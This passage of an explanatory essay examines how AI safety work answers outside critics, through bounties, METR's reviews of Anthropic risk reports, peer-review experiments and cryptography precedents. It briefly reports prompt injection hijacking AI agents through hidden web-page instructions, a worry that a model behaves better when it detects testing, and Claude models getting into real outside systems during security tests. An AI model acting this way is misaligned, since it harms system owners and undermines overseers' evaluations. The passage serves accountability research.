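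The largest developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI's bounty for ordinary security vulnerabilities had already rewarded 409 of them since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety problems, such as AI agents that take harmful actions. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in occasional private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. In May 2025 Anthropic ended one bounty for testing its model safeguards and started another that was invitation-only, though anyone could apply for an invitation. For ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic (2026) now points people to a bug bounty with a direct submission form.

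A bounty's rules can exclude serious problems. OpenAI's safety bounty covers text that hijacks somebody's AI agent, but only if the hijacking works at least half the time. If a tester hides an instruction in a web page and it takes over the agent in 8 of 20 attempts, or 40%, the report doesn't qualify. But if 1,000 people's agents later read the page, the instruction would hijack about 400 of them. With Longpre and Appel's form, the tester would instead report the frequency, and the company would judge how much it matters.

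Legal protection is also partial. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a set of promises that its customers can choose to adopt. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) says these include not taking legal action over good-faith research. The promises cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Derek Johnson wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic generally control outside testing more tightly. OpenAI, for instance, selects its own network of testers, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year.

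*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, compared 12 reporting systems and concluded that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present". Only three of the systems let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and there was little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors with similar models. Reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of form-filling, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The researchers' own system requires only six answers and can prepare one report for many recipients. Anyone can use it, but when it launched in July 2026 only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

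All these schemes suit people who can reproduce a fault, such as a nurse who finds that a chatbot regularly gives dangerous advice about doses. Ruth could report a model that breaks a promise, but a bounty team would have little use for her argument that nobody should train a system both to keep promises and to accept every correction.

### Checking a company's own verdict

AI companies also publish arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Anyone may criticise the public versions, but much of the evidence is confidential. Since 2025, the AI company Anthropic has let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, read some of its confidential evidence. The first result was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts.

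A review from spring 2026 shows what reviewers can find with this access. Anthropic had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk of it automating dangerous research was therefore very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met that threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* described several faults in the survey. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so sixteen reassuring answers would have been compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. Anthropic staff followed up with only the five employees who had at first given more worrying answers, asking them to clarify what they meant, which could have nudged them towards lower estimates. One of the five never directly answered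 the question, yet Anthropic's summary treated that person as a "no".

METR (2026) concluded that the evidence was inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use without any sign of such automation. It expected Anthropic to correct the summary and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. Any psychologist who designs surveys could have spotted the problem with the answer options, but METR saw the questionnaire only because Anthropic shared it privately.

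METR's earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report for the same model had a similar outcome. METR (2026) found several claims weak without more analysis, and worried that the model might behave better when it could tell it was being tested. METR still accepted the report's overall conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review of the survey. It could also have vetoed a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. Anthropic changed the terms in October 2026, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can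 still remove sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day.

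The best-documented effect of METR's access came in August 2026, while Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts to give to METR. Anthropic had already searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The staff came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

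Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

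The point about authority is hard to answer, because a company that grants access can also end it. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. METR has published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which a reviewer that was too close would probably avoid. But in its 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 and the July models, it also accepted the company's main conclusions about catastrophic risk. That could be because the conclusions were right. A second reviewer with no social ties to the company would help settle the question. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought it should request one next time.

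Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access, joining Anthropic in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But nobody can volunteer for this kind of review, because the company chooses who sees the evidence.

### Writing to the government

Governments sometimes invite comments from anyone. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. It published them and released the plan that July without answering them one by one.

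The government didn't have to respond to comments on its policy plan. An American agency that makes a binding regulation generally must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike the regulation down if it doesn't, but policy plans aren't covered by this requirement. Longpre and colleagues count the plan among the frameworks that are beginning to require reports of AI incidents, which is close to what they had been asking for. But the government could have got that idea from any of thousands of people, or from its own staff, so a commenter can't tell whether their comment made a difference.

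### Closed, or tired of repeating itself?

| Channel | Who may speak | Who has to reply | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldviews contest | Anyone | Nobody, though judges chose winners | None named |
| Reviews of Carlsmith's report | Invited reviewers | Nobody, but Carlsmith did | A new survey question |
| AI-Plans | Anyone | Nobody | None named |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Anyone with a fault in scope | OpenAI's staff assess reports | Too new to tell |
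| METR's reviews | Evaluators the company admits | Nobody, but Anthropic responded | An expected correction and a wider search |
| AI Action Plan | Anyone | Nobody | None traceable |

Critics who call the field closed have a good case here. Nobody had to answer arguments made in places open to anyone, and most of the critics who got detailed answers had been invited. The bounties are a partial exception, but only for people who report a fault rather than make an argument.

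Insiders reply that most objections repeat points they have already dealt with. The 2017 prize and ARC's contest offer some support for this, because the judges kept seeing ideas they already knew.

Both complaints can be true, largely because replying takes time. If an expert needs half an hour to answer an objection properly and receives 135 of them, the number the worldviews contest drew, answering them all would take 67.5 hours. If nine in ten repeat old points, and the expert can answer those in two minutes with a link, the total falls to about 11 hours. But this requires an existing answer to that exact objection, not just to a similar one. ARC's reviewer once defended a counterexample through several long exchanges before discovering that he and the entrant were discussing different proposals.

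A critic can make that mistake less likely by quoting the closest published answer and explaining where it fails. This might take an afternoon of reading for Carlsmith's argument, but an outsider can't do it for a conclusion that rests on redacted evidence.

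## Are expert reviewers fair to unfamiliar work and unknown authors?

An author who gets a bad review can't tell how much the verdict depended on the idea and how much on the reviewer's habits, the author's name or luck. Finding out takes an experiment, such as giving the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI safety proposals, but researchers have done it in finance and machine learning and run related tests in medicine.

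### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the most careful test, which used grant proposals for research on endocrine (hormone) disease. An American medical school had invited the proposals and received 150, each about six pages long and by a single author. The school's own researchers, 142 of them from inside and outside the field, each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact. They didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

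Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals close to their own work. They measured closeness by comparing a proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's publications. The closest evaluators scored about one point lower than the most distant ones. Evaluators were assigned at random, so the gap can't be explained by specialists receiving worse proposals. The researchers think specialists notice more faults. If so, their lower scores are also better informed, and the unfairness comes from comparing proposals read by different kinds of evaluators. Ranking the proposals by their closest evaluators' scores alone would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places.

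Specialists may be kinder when they know whose work they are reviewing. Boudreau and colleagues contrast their result with Li's study of the US National Institutes of Health, where committees know who the applicants are. Li found that proposals citing committee members were more likely to be funded. Similarly, Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, was the adviser most optimistic about its research in 2016. Specialists may judge outsiders' work severely without showing them this goodwill.

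Very novel proposals also scored lower. The team counted a proposal as novel if many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored low enough to make the overall relationship negative. This finding is less secure than the one on closeness, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. It rests on the 689 scores, out of 2,130, for proposals by authors at the university, whose publication records the team could take into account. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that very novel ideas are worse on average.

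Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied 49 journals in the life and physical sciences and found no penalty for novelty. They treated a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that other papers rarely cite together. The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. Editors at *Cell*, a leading biology journal, favoured novel papers even when reviewers had been equally enthusiastic about less novel ones.

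However, conventional papers had a bigger advantage. Journals accepted the most conventional fifth 19.9 points more often than the least conventional. A paper can be both novel and conventional, because Teplitskiy and colleagues measured novelty by the most unusual combinations in its reference list and conventionality by the typical ones. Papers with a few surprising combinations in an otherwise ordinary list had the best prospects. *Moti's Journey* is unusual almost throughout, so it would probably not benefit.

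The journal study also leaves out many rejected manuscripts. The team usually needed a paper's published reference list to measure its novelty, so unpublished manuscripts were excluded, and nearly half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. If the strangest papers are the ones that never get published, the study can't show how reviewers treated them.

Even so, both studies can be right. Karim Lakhani is a co-author of both, and the later one offers an explanation based on a model by Gross and Bergstrom. A grant proposal asks reviewers to back an idea before anybody has tested it, whereas a paper arrives with results. Suppose reviewers give a surprising idea a 10% chance of being true and a familiar one 60%. As proposals, the familiar idea is the better bet. Now suppose each author reports a result that is ten times as likely if the idea is true. The chances rise to

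$$\frac{0.1\times 10}{0.1\times 10+0.9}\approx 53\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{0.6\times 10}{0.6\times 10+0.4}\approx 94\%$$

The familiar idea is still more likely to be true, but the surprising one makes a more interesting paper because it has moved reviewers' opinions by 43 points, compared with 34 for the familiar one. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how unbiased reviewers could reject a novel proposal and later welcome the paper that came out of it.

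Evidence from other funders fits this explanation. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) describes a study of the European Research Council, a large public funder, in which applicants with a history of high-risk research did worse, mostly at the first stage, when panels see only a brief description and a CV. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reviews further work on this bias and suggests that grant reviewers focus too much on feasibility and what might go wrong. Journals may accept novel papers more readily but seem to take longer to process them, according to Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), which draws on 700,000 publications.

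### What is a famous name worth?

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which a journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some only Inoua's, and some neither. The finance paper hadn't appeared anywhere, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it. The fairest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had named no author.

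| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name even thought the figures and tables were better. If an editor passed the paper only when neither of two reviewers recommended rejection, it would pass about 60% of the time under Smith's name, 27% with no name and 12% under Inoua's. A laureate's record is evidence that the work is sound, which could justify some of this difference. But the record should matter much less once a reviewer can read the whole paper, and it can hardly justify a fivefold difference.

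Inoua did somewhat better when the invitation named him. Reviewers who accepted a little-known author's paper were more lenient, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained. This is mildly encouraging for anyone submitting to the Alignment Journal, which shows reviewers the author's name but also lets them volunteer for a particular paper.

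The experiment used one paper in one field, and a Nobel laureate is an extreme case, so ordinary differences in reputation presumably have a smaller effect. But the disadvantage may be greater for someone like Tom, the retired engineer with the harm score, who has neither the university post nor the academic field that Inoua had. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. This is a correlation, since each conference chose its own rules, but it concerns ordinary researchers in a field close to AI.

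Hiding authors' names works best when it's mandatory. The Living Library's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* describes a study of 156,015 submissions to 57 journals, mostly in physics, whose publisher encouraged but didn't require authors to remove their names. More prestigious authors were less likely to remove theirs, so under such a policy a missing name hints that the author isn't famous.

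### Do journals miss the best work?

Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. *Peer review and gatekeeping* (Bloom, 2014) lists the journals as *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts, and other journals later published 757 of the rest. The accepted papers drew more citations on average, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*. But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

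This is less damning than it sounds. Rejected papers made up 757 of the 819 that reached print, so even if the editors had chosen at random, all of the top 14 would be rejected papers about a third of the time:

$$\left(\frac{757}{819}\right)^{14}\approx 0.33$$

Skilled editors should have caught at least one of the 14 more often than that. So the result is some, but not strong, evidence that their skill at picking good papers didn't extend to the most influential ones.

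Siler's team suggested that methods that raise the average quality of published work may also raise the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work, according to EASE's *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), a digest from an association of science editors. Statsguy's *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?* objects that the study has no data showing that journals reject radical work, and that citations are a poor measure of groundbreaking research. The objection seems right, since a large, routine drug trial can collect thousands of citations while a strange idea that turns out to be correct may collect very few for years.

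Other studies suggest that editors judge ordinary papers fairly well. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* tracked rejected papers to the journals that eventually published them. For 93% of the journals studied, the papers they rejected did worse than the median paper in the journals that later accepted them.

Reviewers also let weak papers through. In *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, Bornmann and Daniel (2010) used later citations to judge a leading chemistry journal's decisions, and estimated that the journal could get 78% of its acceptances right.

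### How much is luck?

In 2021 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference secretly gave about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues compared the results for 882 papers.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
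| First committee did not | 96 | 580 |

The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same number at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 found 26% disagreement across 166 papers.

The 23% disagreement rate makes the process look more consistent than it is, because most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a follow-up survey, 48% of responses from senior committee members described these papers as borderline. But sometimes one committee found a wrong proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

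For someone with a rejected paper, the useful figure is 14.9%, the share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted. This is an average over papers with very different prospects. One simple picture that fits the results is that 54% of papers have no chance and the other 46% get in about half the time. After $n$ rejections, the chance that the next committee accepts the paper is then

$$\frac{0.46\times 0.51^{n}}{0.46\times 0.51^{n}+0.54}\times 0.49$$

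That gives 15% after one rejection, 9% after two and 5% after three. Real papers don't fall into two neat groups, and authors can improve them between attempts. Still, the calculation shows why one rejection is weak evidence against a paper and several independent rejections are much stronger evidence.

The experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement a little. Authors knew they had two sets of reviews, and in 50 cases they replied only to the committee that gave higher scores.

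More recently, in *The Review Lottery* (2026), the independent researcher Huang used public review scores from the ICLR conference to model how often a second committee would disagree with the first about the same papers. The model's estimated disagreement rate for 2017 to 2025 is 20% to 25%. In a check against the 2021 experiment that left out withdrawn papers, one version of the model predicted 22% disagreement, but the actual rate was 27%.

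Submissions to ICLR grew about 24-fold over those years, but Huang found no clear rise in disagreement among reviewers. This is evidence against Tang, Handfield and Garcia's assumption that reviews get much noisier as reviewers' workloads grow. It isn't conclusive, because a growing share of authors withdrew their papers before a decision, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

### Do people from other fields solve problems that specialists can't?

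InnoCentive is a company that posts other firms' unsolved research problems online and offers cash prizes for solutions. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 of these problems, which had an average prize of about $30,000. The firms' own scientists had already failed to solve most of them. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them.

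Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed 320 people who had submitted solutions and found that those who placed the problem further from their own expertise were more likely to have won. Each step away on a seven-point scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. The effect was small and only weakly significant, and the sample included just 39 winners. When they left out people who had worked in teams, the effect was not significant. They also found that women were considerably more likely to win than men, though only seven of the winners were women. They suggested that scientists kept at a distance by the establishment bring different approaches.

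In the survey, 65% of these solvers had doctorates, and nearly three quarters of the winners had adapted an existing solution. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their entries, compared with 33 for the others. Even among such qualified solvers, only 75 of roughly 1,640 submissions won, or about one in 22.

The firms could also check the answers. InnoCentive's staff helped them define beforehand what would count as a solution, and 58% of the problems required the solver to show that the solution worked. If a firm needs a chemical that keeps an enzyme stable in alkaline conditions, its laboratory can mix the two and measure whether the enzyme stays stable. The result doesn't depend on whether the chemical was suggested by a biologist or a physicist, or whether the firm's scientists found the reasoning odd.

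### Would safety proposals fare the same?

None of these samples consists of safety proposals, and nearly all the authors were trained researchers writing for their own or a neighbouring field. The effects of authors' names and luck probably apply to safety proposals too, because they don't seem specific to finance or machine learning. Reputation may matter even more in AI safety, a small field where reviewers often know one another. Switching to AI reviewers wouldn't remove the problem, since at least some models also favoured papers with prestigious affiliations.

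The grant experiment is the better guide to how reviewers treat novelty, because most outside proposals describe untested ideas. But the size of the penalty it found may not apply to AI safety, because even the strangest proposal in the experiment was a medical researcher's idea about endocrine disease, whereas Laukkonen asks machine-learning researchers to take Buddhist emptiness seriously. Part of the penalty may also be deserved. An author can sometimes avoid it by adding a result, as Maximilian Snyder did in the 2023 contest with a contradiction that anyone can check by hand.

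The 14.9% chance of success with a second committee doesn't apply to unsolicited AI safety proposals. NeurIPS committees accepted nearly a quarter of the papers in the experiment, and good proposals are probably much rarer than that. If only one in a hundred is good, most second reviews will agree with the first. But a mistaken rejection may do more lasting harm. Other journals published 80% of the papers that the three medical journals rejected, while an outside proposal rejected by the Alignment Journal may have no comparable journal to try.

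The InnoCentive results apply only where somebody can test the answer. An outsider could submit testable work by entering ARC's 2026 programming contest, where a computer scored the entries, or by supplying a proof for Lean to check. Nobody can run a comparable test on the claim that an AI raised like a child will stay trustworthy once it is more capable than its teachers. Reviewers have to rely on judgement for that kind of proposal. The studies of peer review barely measure the harm from a wrong acceptance, because most of them assess only whether the author got a fair decision.

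## How did cryptography, nuclear power and medicine judge new ideas?

Other fields have also had to judge ideas that would be dangerous if wrong. Cryptographers publish a new design and invite everyone to attack it. American nuclear regulators had a committee review a new way of calculating risk, and doctors tested a new theory of ulcers in clinical trials.

### Anyone can make a cipher they can't break

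Cryptography is the science of protecting messages from people who shouldn't read or alter them. Cryptographers also get proposals from outsiders, often from someone who has invented a cipher and tried hard to break it without success. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, replied to these inventors in his 1998 essay "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer". His main point, as given in *Schneier's Law*, is that anyone from "the most clueless amateur" to a leading expert can invent a cipher and fail to find its flaws. Charles Babbage had noticed in 1864 that people were overconfident about the ciphers they invented.

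Suppose that one amateur cipher in 100 is secure, and that an inventor would fail to break 99% of the insecure ones. These numbers are invented. After the inventor has tried and failed, the chance that the cipher is secure is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\times 0.99}\approx 1.01\%$$

which is almost exactly what it was before. If experts then spend a year on the cipher, and would break 95% of insecure ones in that time, their failure raises the chance to about 17%. That is much better evidence, but the cipher is still probably insecure.

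Schneier advises amateurs to start by breaking other people's ciphers. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (1999), he wrote that practice is the only way to learn cryptanalysis, the craft of breaking ciphers. Publishing a few breaks also gives experts a reason to look at an amateur's own design. The Alignment Journal welcomes counterexamples, so outsiders to AI safety can start in a similar way.

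Repairing a cipher after each attack doesn't make it trustworthy. Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, imagined an engineer whose first bridge collapses after a day, the next after three days and the next after two weeks. The fourth has stood for a month, the longest so far, but few people would want to drive over it. ARC's counterexample review has the same weakness if it ends when the critic runs out of ideas.

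Amateurish cryptography does get into real products. The Open Smart Grid Protocol, a standard for equipment such as electricity meters, used a function called the OMA digest to check that messages were genuine. *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography* (Schneier, 2015) quotes researchers who could recover the function's secret key after 13 queries, or four with a cleverer method. The protocol derived its encryption key from the same secret, so an attacker could read messages as well as forge them.

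### Seventeen years, then a weekend

A large enough quantum computer could break most of the public-key cryptography that protects the internet. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, asked for replacements. It received 82 entries and accepted 69 as complete, then cut these to 26 for the second round and 15 for the third. In July 2022 it picked four to standardise and kept four more for a fourth round. The designs were public, and anyone could post an attack on them. In its *Third Round Status Report*, NIST thanked the cryptographers who had analysed the entries and said it couldn't have chosen without them.

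Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had proposed in 2005, was one of the three finalists for digital signatures. During the third round, Ward Beullens found attacks that made its smallest version about a million times easier to break, but the designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements. Beullens then described a simpler attack, based on guessing, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. Each guess takes about three and a half hours to check and is right about one time in 15, so recovering a secret key takes 53 hours on average.

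Beullens's attack could break the smallest second-round version of Rainbow in a weekend on one laptop. Breaking the equivalent version in the final round would take an estimated 256 times as much work, which is a year and a half on one laptop or a weekend on 256. The larger versions were harder to break, but the attack was enough to end Rainbow's candidacy.

SIKE, a scheme for agreeing on a secret key, failed even more suddenly. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed the underlying method in 2011, and NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round on 5 July 2022 (Castryck and Decru, 2023). On 30 July, a user called Doge Protocol (2022) reported on NIST's public forum, in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, that Castryck and Decru had broken SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Sutherland (2022) reported in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that their code also solved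 a $50,000 challenge from Microsoft in under five minutes.

The secret in SIKE is a long path through a network of mathematical curves. Each user publishes the end of their path and some extra points that the other user needs. In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used those extra points to test a guess about the start of the path without knowing the rest. If a path had 100 steps with three choices at each, an attacker who could check one step at a time would need at most 300 guesses, compared with up to $3^{100}$, a 48-digit number, for one who had to guess whole paths. The real attack is more complicated, but this is roughly why it was so fast.

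The test depends on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed the method that the test broke. Specialists had studied SIKE for years before Castryck and Decru found the flaw by connecting SIKE with a different part of mathematics. This offers outsiders some encouragement, although both were experienced cryptographers.

If a cryptographic scheme goes unbroken for years, that is good evidence of its security only if capable people were trying to break it. Beullens observed that attacks on Rainbow's family of schemes seemed to have levelled off after 2008, until NIST's contest gave researchers a reason to look again. Similarly, an AI safety proposal may have no known flaw after five years on a preprint server only because nobody has read it.

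AI systems can now find some attacks on cryptographic schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a faster attack on HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST contest that had survived two rounds of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. It cut the expected work of breaking HAWK's smallest version from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The person supervising the model knew theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography.

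Researchers could check the HAWK attack by running it from start to finish and seeing whether it recovered the key. The same project also produced an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but that attack is far too slow to check by running it. The model needed a week to find it, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. HAWK's designers had known about the attack on their scheme since June. In the newsletter *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, qtonicquantum reports that they withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement.

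### Two weeks with the lattice results

The November 2026 attack targeted standards already in use. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two winners of NIST's contest, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Certain problems about these grids seem very hard, even for a quantum computer. The standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make the keys shorter but also give attackers an opening. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns.

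According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published them on 30 November. A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), issued its assessment on the day of publication, 14 days after its first members saw the results. The Alignment Journal allows twice as long for a review.

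CIRG lists 21 members, including Dan Boneh of Stanford, Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT and Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research. They serve in a personal capacity. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that a security engineer at Anthropic announced the panel and then clarified that it was independent of the company. CIRG's website didn't explain how the panel picks cases or whether it has any formal authority.

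According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current standards than older attacks, which are already hopelessly slow. Even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to run it. The panel used AI models to help with that estimate. The attack matters because of how the computation it needs grows. As a simplified example, suppose the number of operations once grew as $2^n$, where $n$ measures the size of the structure, and now grows as $n^{\log_2 n}$.

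| Size $n$ | Old work | New work |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | $2^{1024}$ | $2^{100}$ |
| 2,048 | $2^{2048}$ | $2^{121}$ |

Doubling $n$ used to multiply an attacker's work by $2^{1024}$, and now multiplies it by about two million. These formulas leave out the enormous overhead that makes the real attack impractical. The standards also keep $n$ at 256 and gain security by adding more components, so the table shows only why cryptographers were worried.

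CIRG expected somebody to improve the attack soon but couldn't say whether this would threaten the standards. It advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, to choose the highest security level they can, and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried. A similar record could be useful in alignment research, because outsiders could see which proposals experts had already attacked and avoid repeating them.

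Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote more starkly that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography "are not really 'post-quantum' at all", though he accepted that the attack is impractical. He and the panel agree on the facts, but Aaronson, a theorist, was asking whether the problem is hard in principle, while the panel was mostly advising people who have to protect data this year. MIRI and its reviewers similarly talked past each other about the use of very slow algorithms.

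Some panel members had a stake in the answer. Months earlier, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had argued that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, a closely related structured kind, "as the foundation of security". It criticised a well-known 2012 paper for assuming that problems on these lattices are hard to solve. Two of that paper's three authors, Lyubashevsky and Chris Peikert, sat on the panel. They are among the best-qualified people to judge the attack, but their reputations are also tied to structured lattices. This conflict of interest would be a serious problem if readers had to trust the panel, but Anthropic had published the papers, so a critic could redo the estimate.

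Public checking continued after the panel reported. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Outsiders can't help with everything, though. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had privately told the US government about other discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Keeping those secret for a while is sensible, since publishing an attack before people can protect themselves would help criminals. But until the details come out, outsiders can't check the officials' claim that there is no "immediate and widespread threat".

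### Nuclear power and the uncheckable number

Nuclear engineers couldn't test reactor safety by inviting the public to cause accidents, so they developed probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened. They map the possible courses of an accident as a tree that branches wherever a safety system may work or fail, then multiply the probabilities along each path.

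In an invented example, a reactor has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a burst cooling pipe. Emergency cooling should then start, but one time in 100 it fails and the fuel melts. The thick containment building should still keep the radioactive material in, but it fails one time in ten.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Repairs | 0.00099 |
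| Fails | Holds | Melted fuel, small release | 0.000009 |
| Fails | Fails | Large release | 0.000001 |

The chance of a large release is $0.001\times0.01\times0.1$, or one in a million per year. Engineers can estimate this without having seen a large release because they have records of pump and valve failures. STPA, the aerospace method for finding unsafe commands, doesn't need these probabilities, but it can't show a regulator which hazard is most likely.

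The calculation has obvious weak points. If a single electrical fault could disable both the cooling and the containment, and is present in one burst in 500, it adds two in a million to the risk, tripling it. If each of the three estimates is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the answer is wrong by a factor of 27, so the true figure could be anywhere from about one in 27 million to one in 37,000. The tree also includes only the accidents that somebody thought of.

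Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the first full study of this kind for the Atomic Energy Commission. Beforehand, commission official Stephen Hanauer had asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to the American Nuclear Society's article *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the final version as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with everyday risks and with falling meteorites, which made reactors look very safe.

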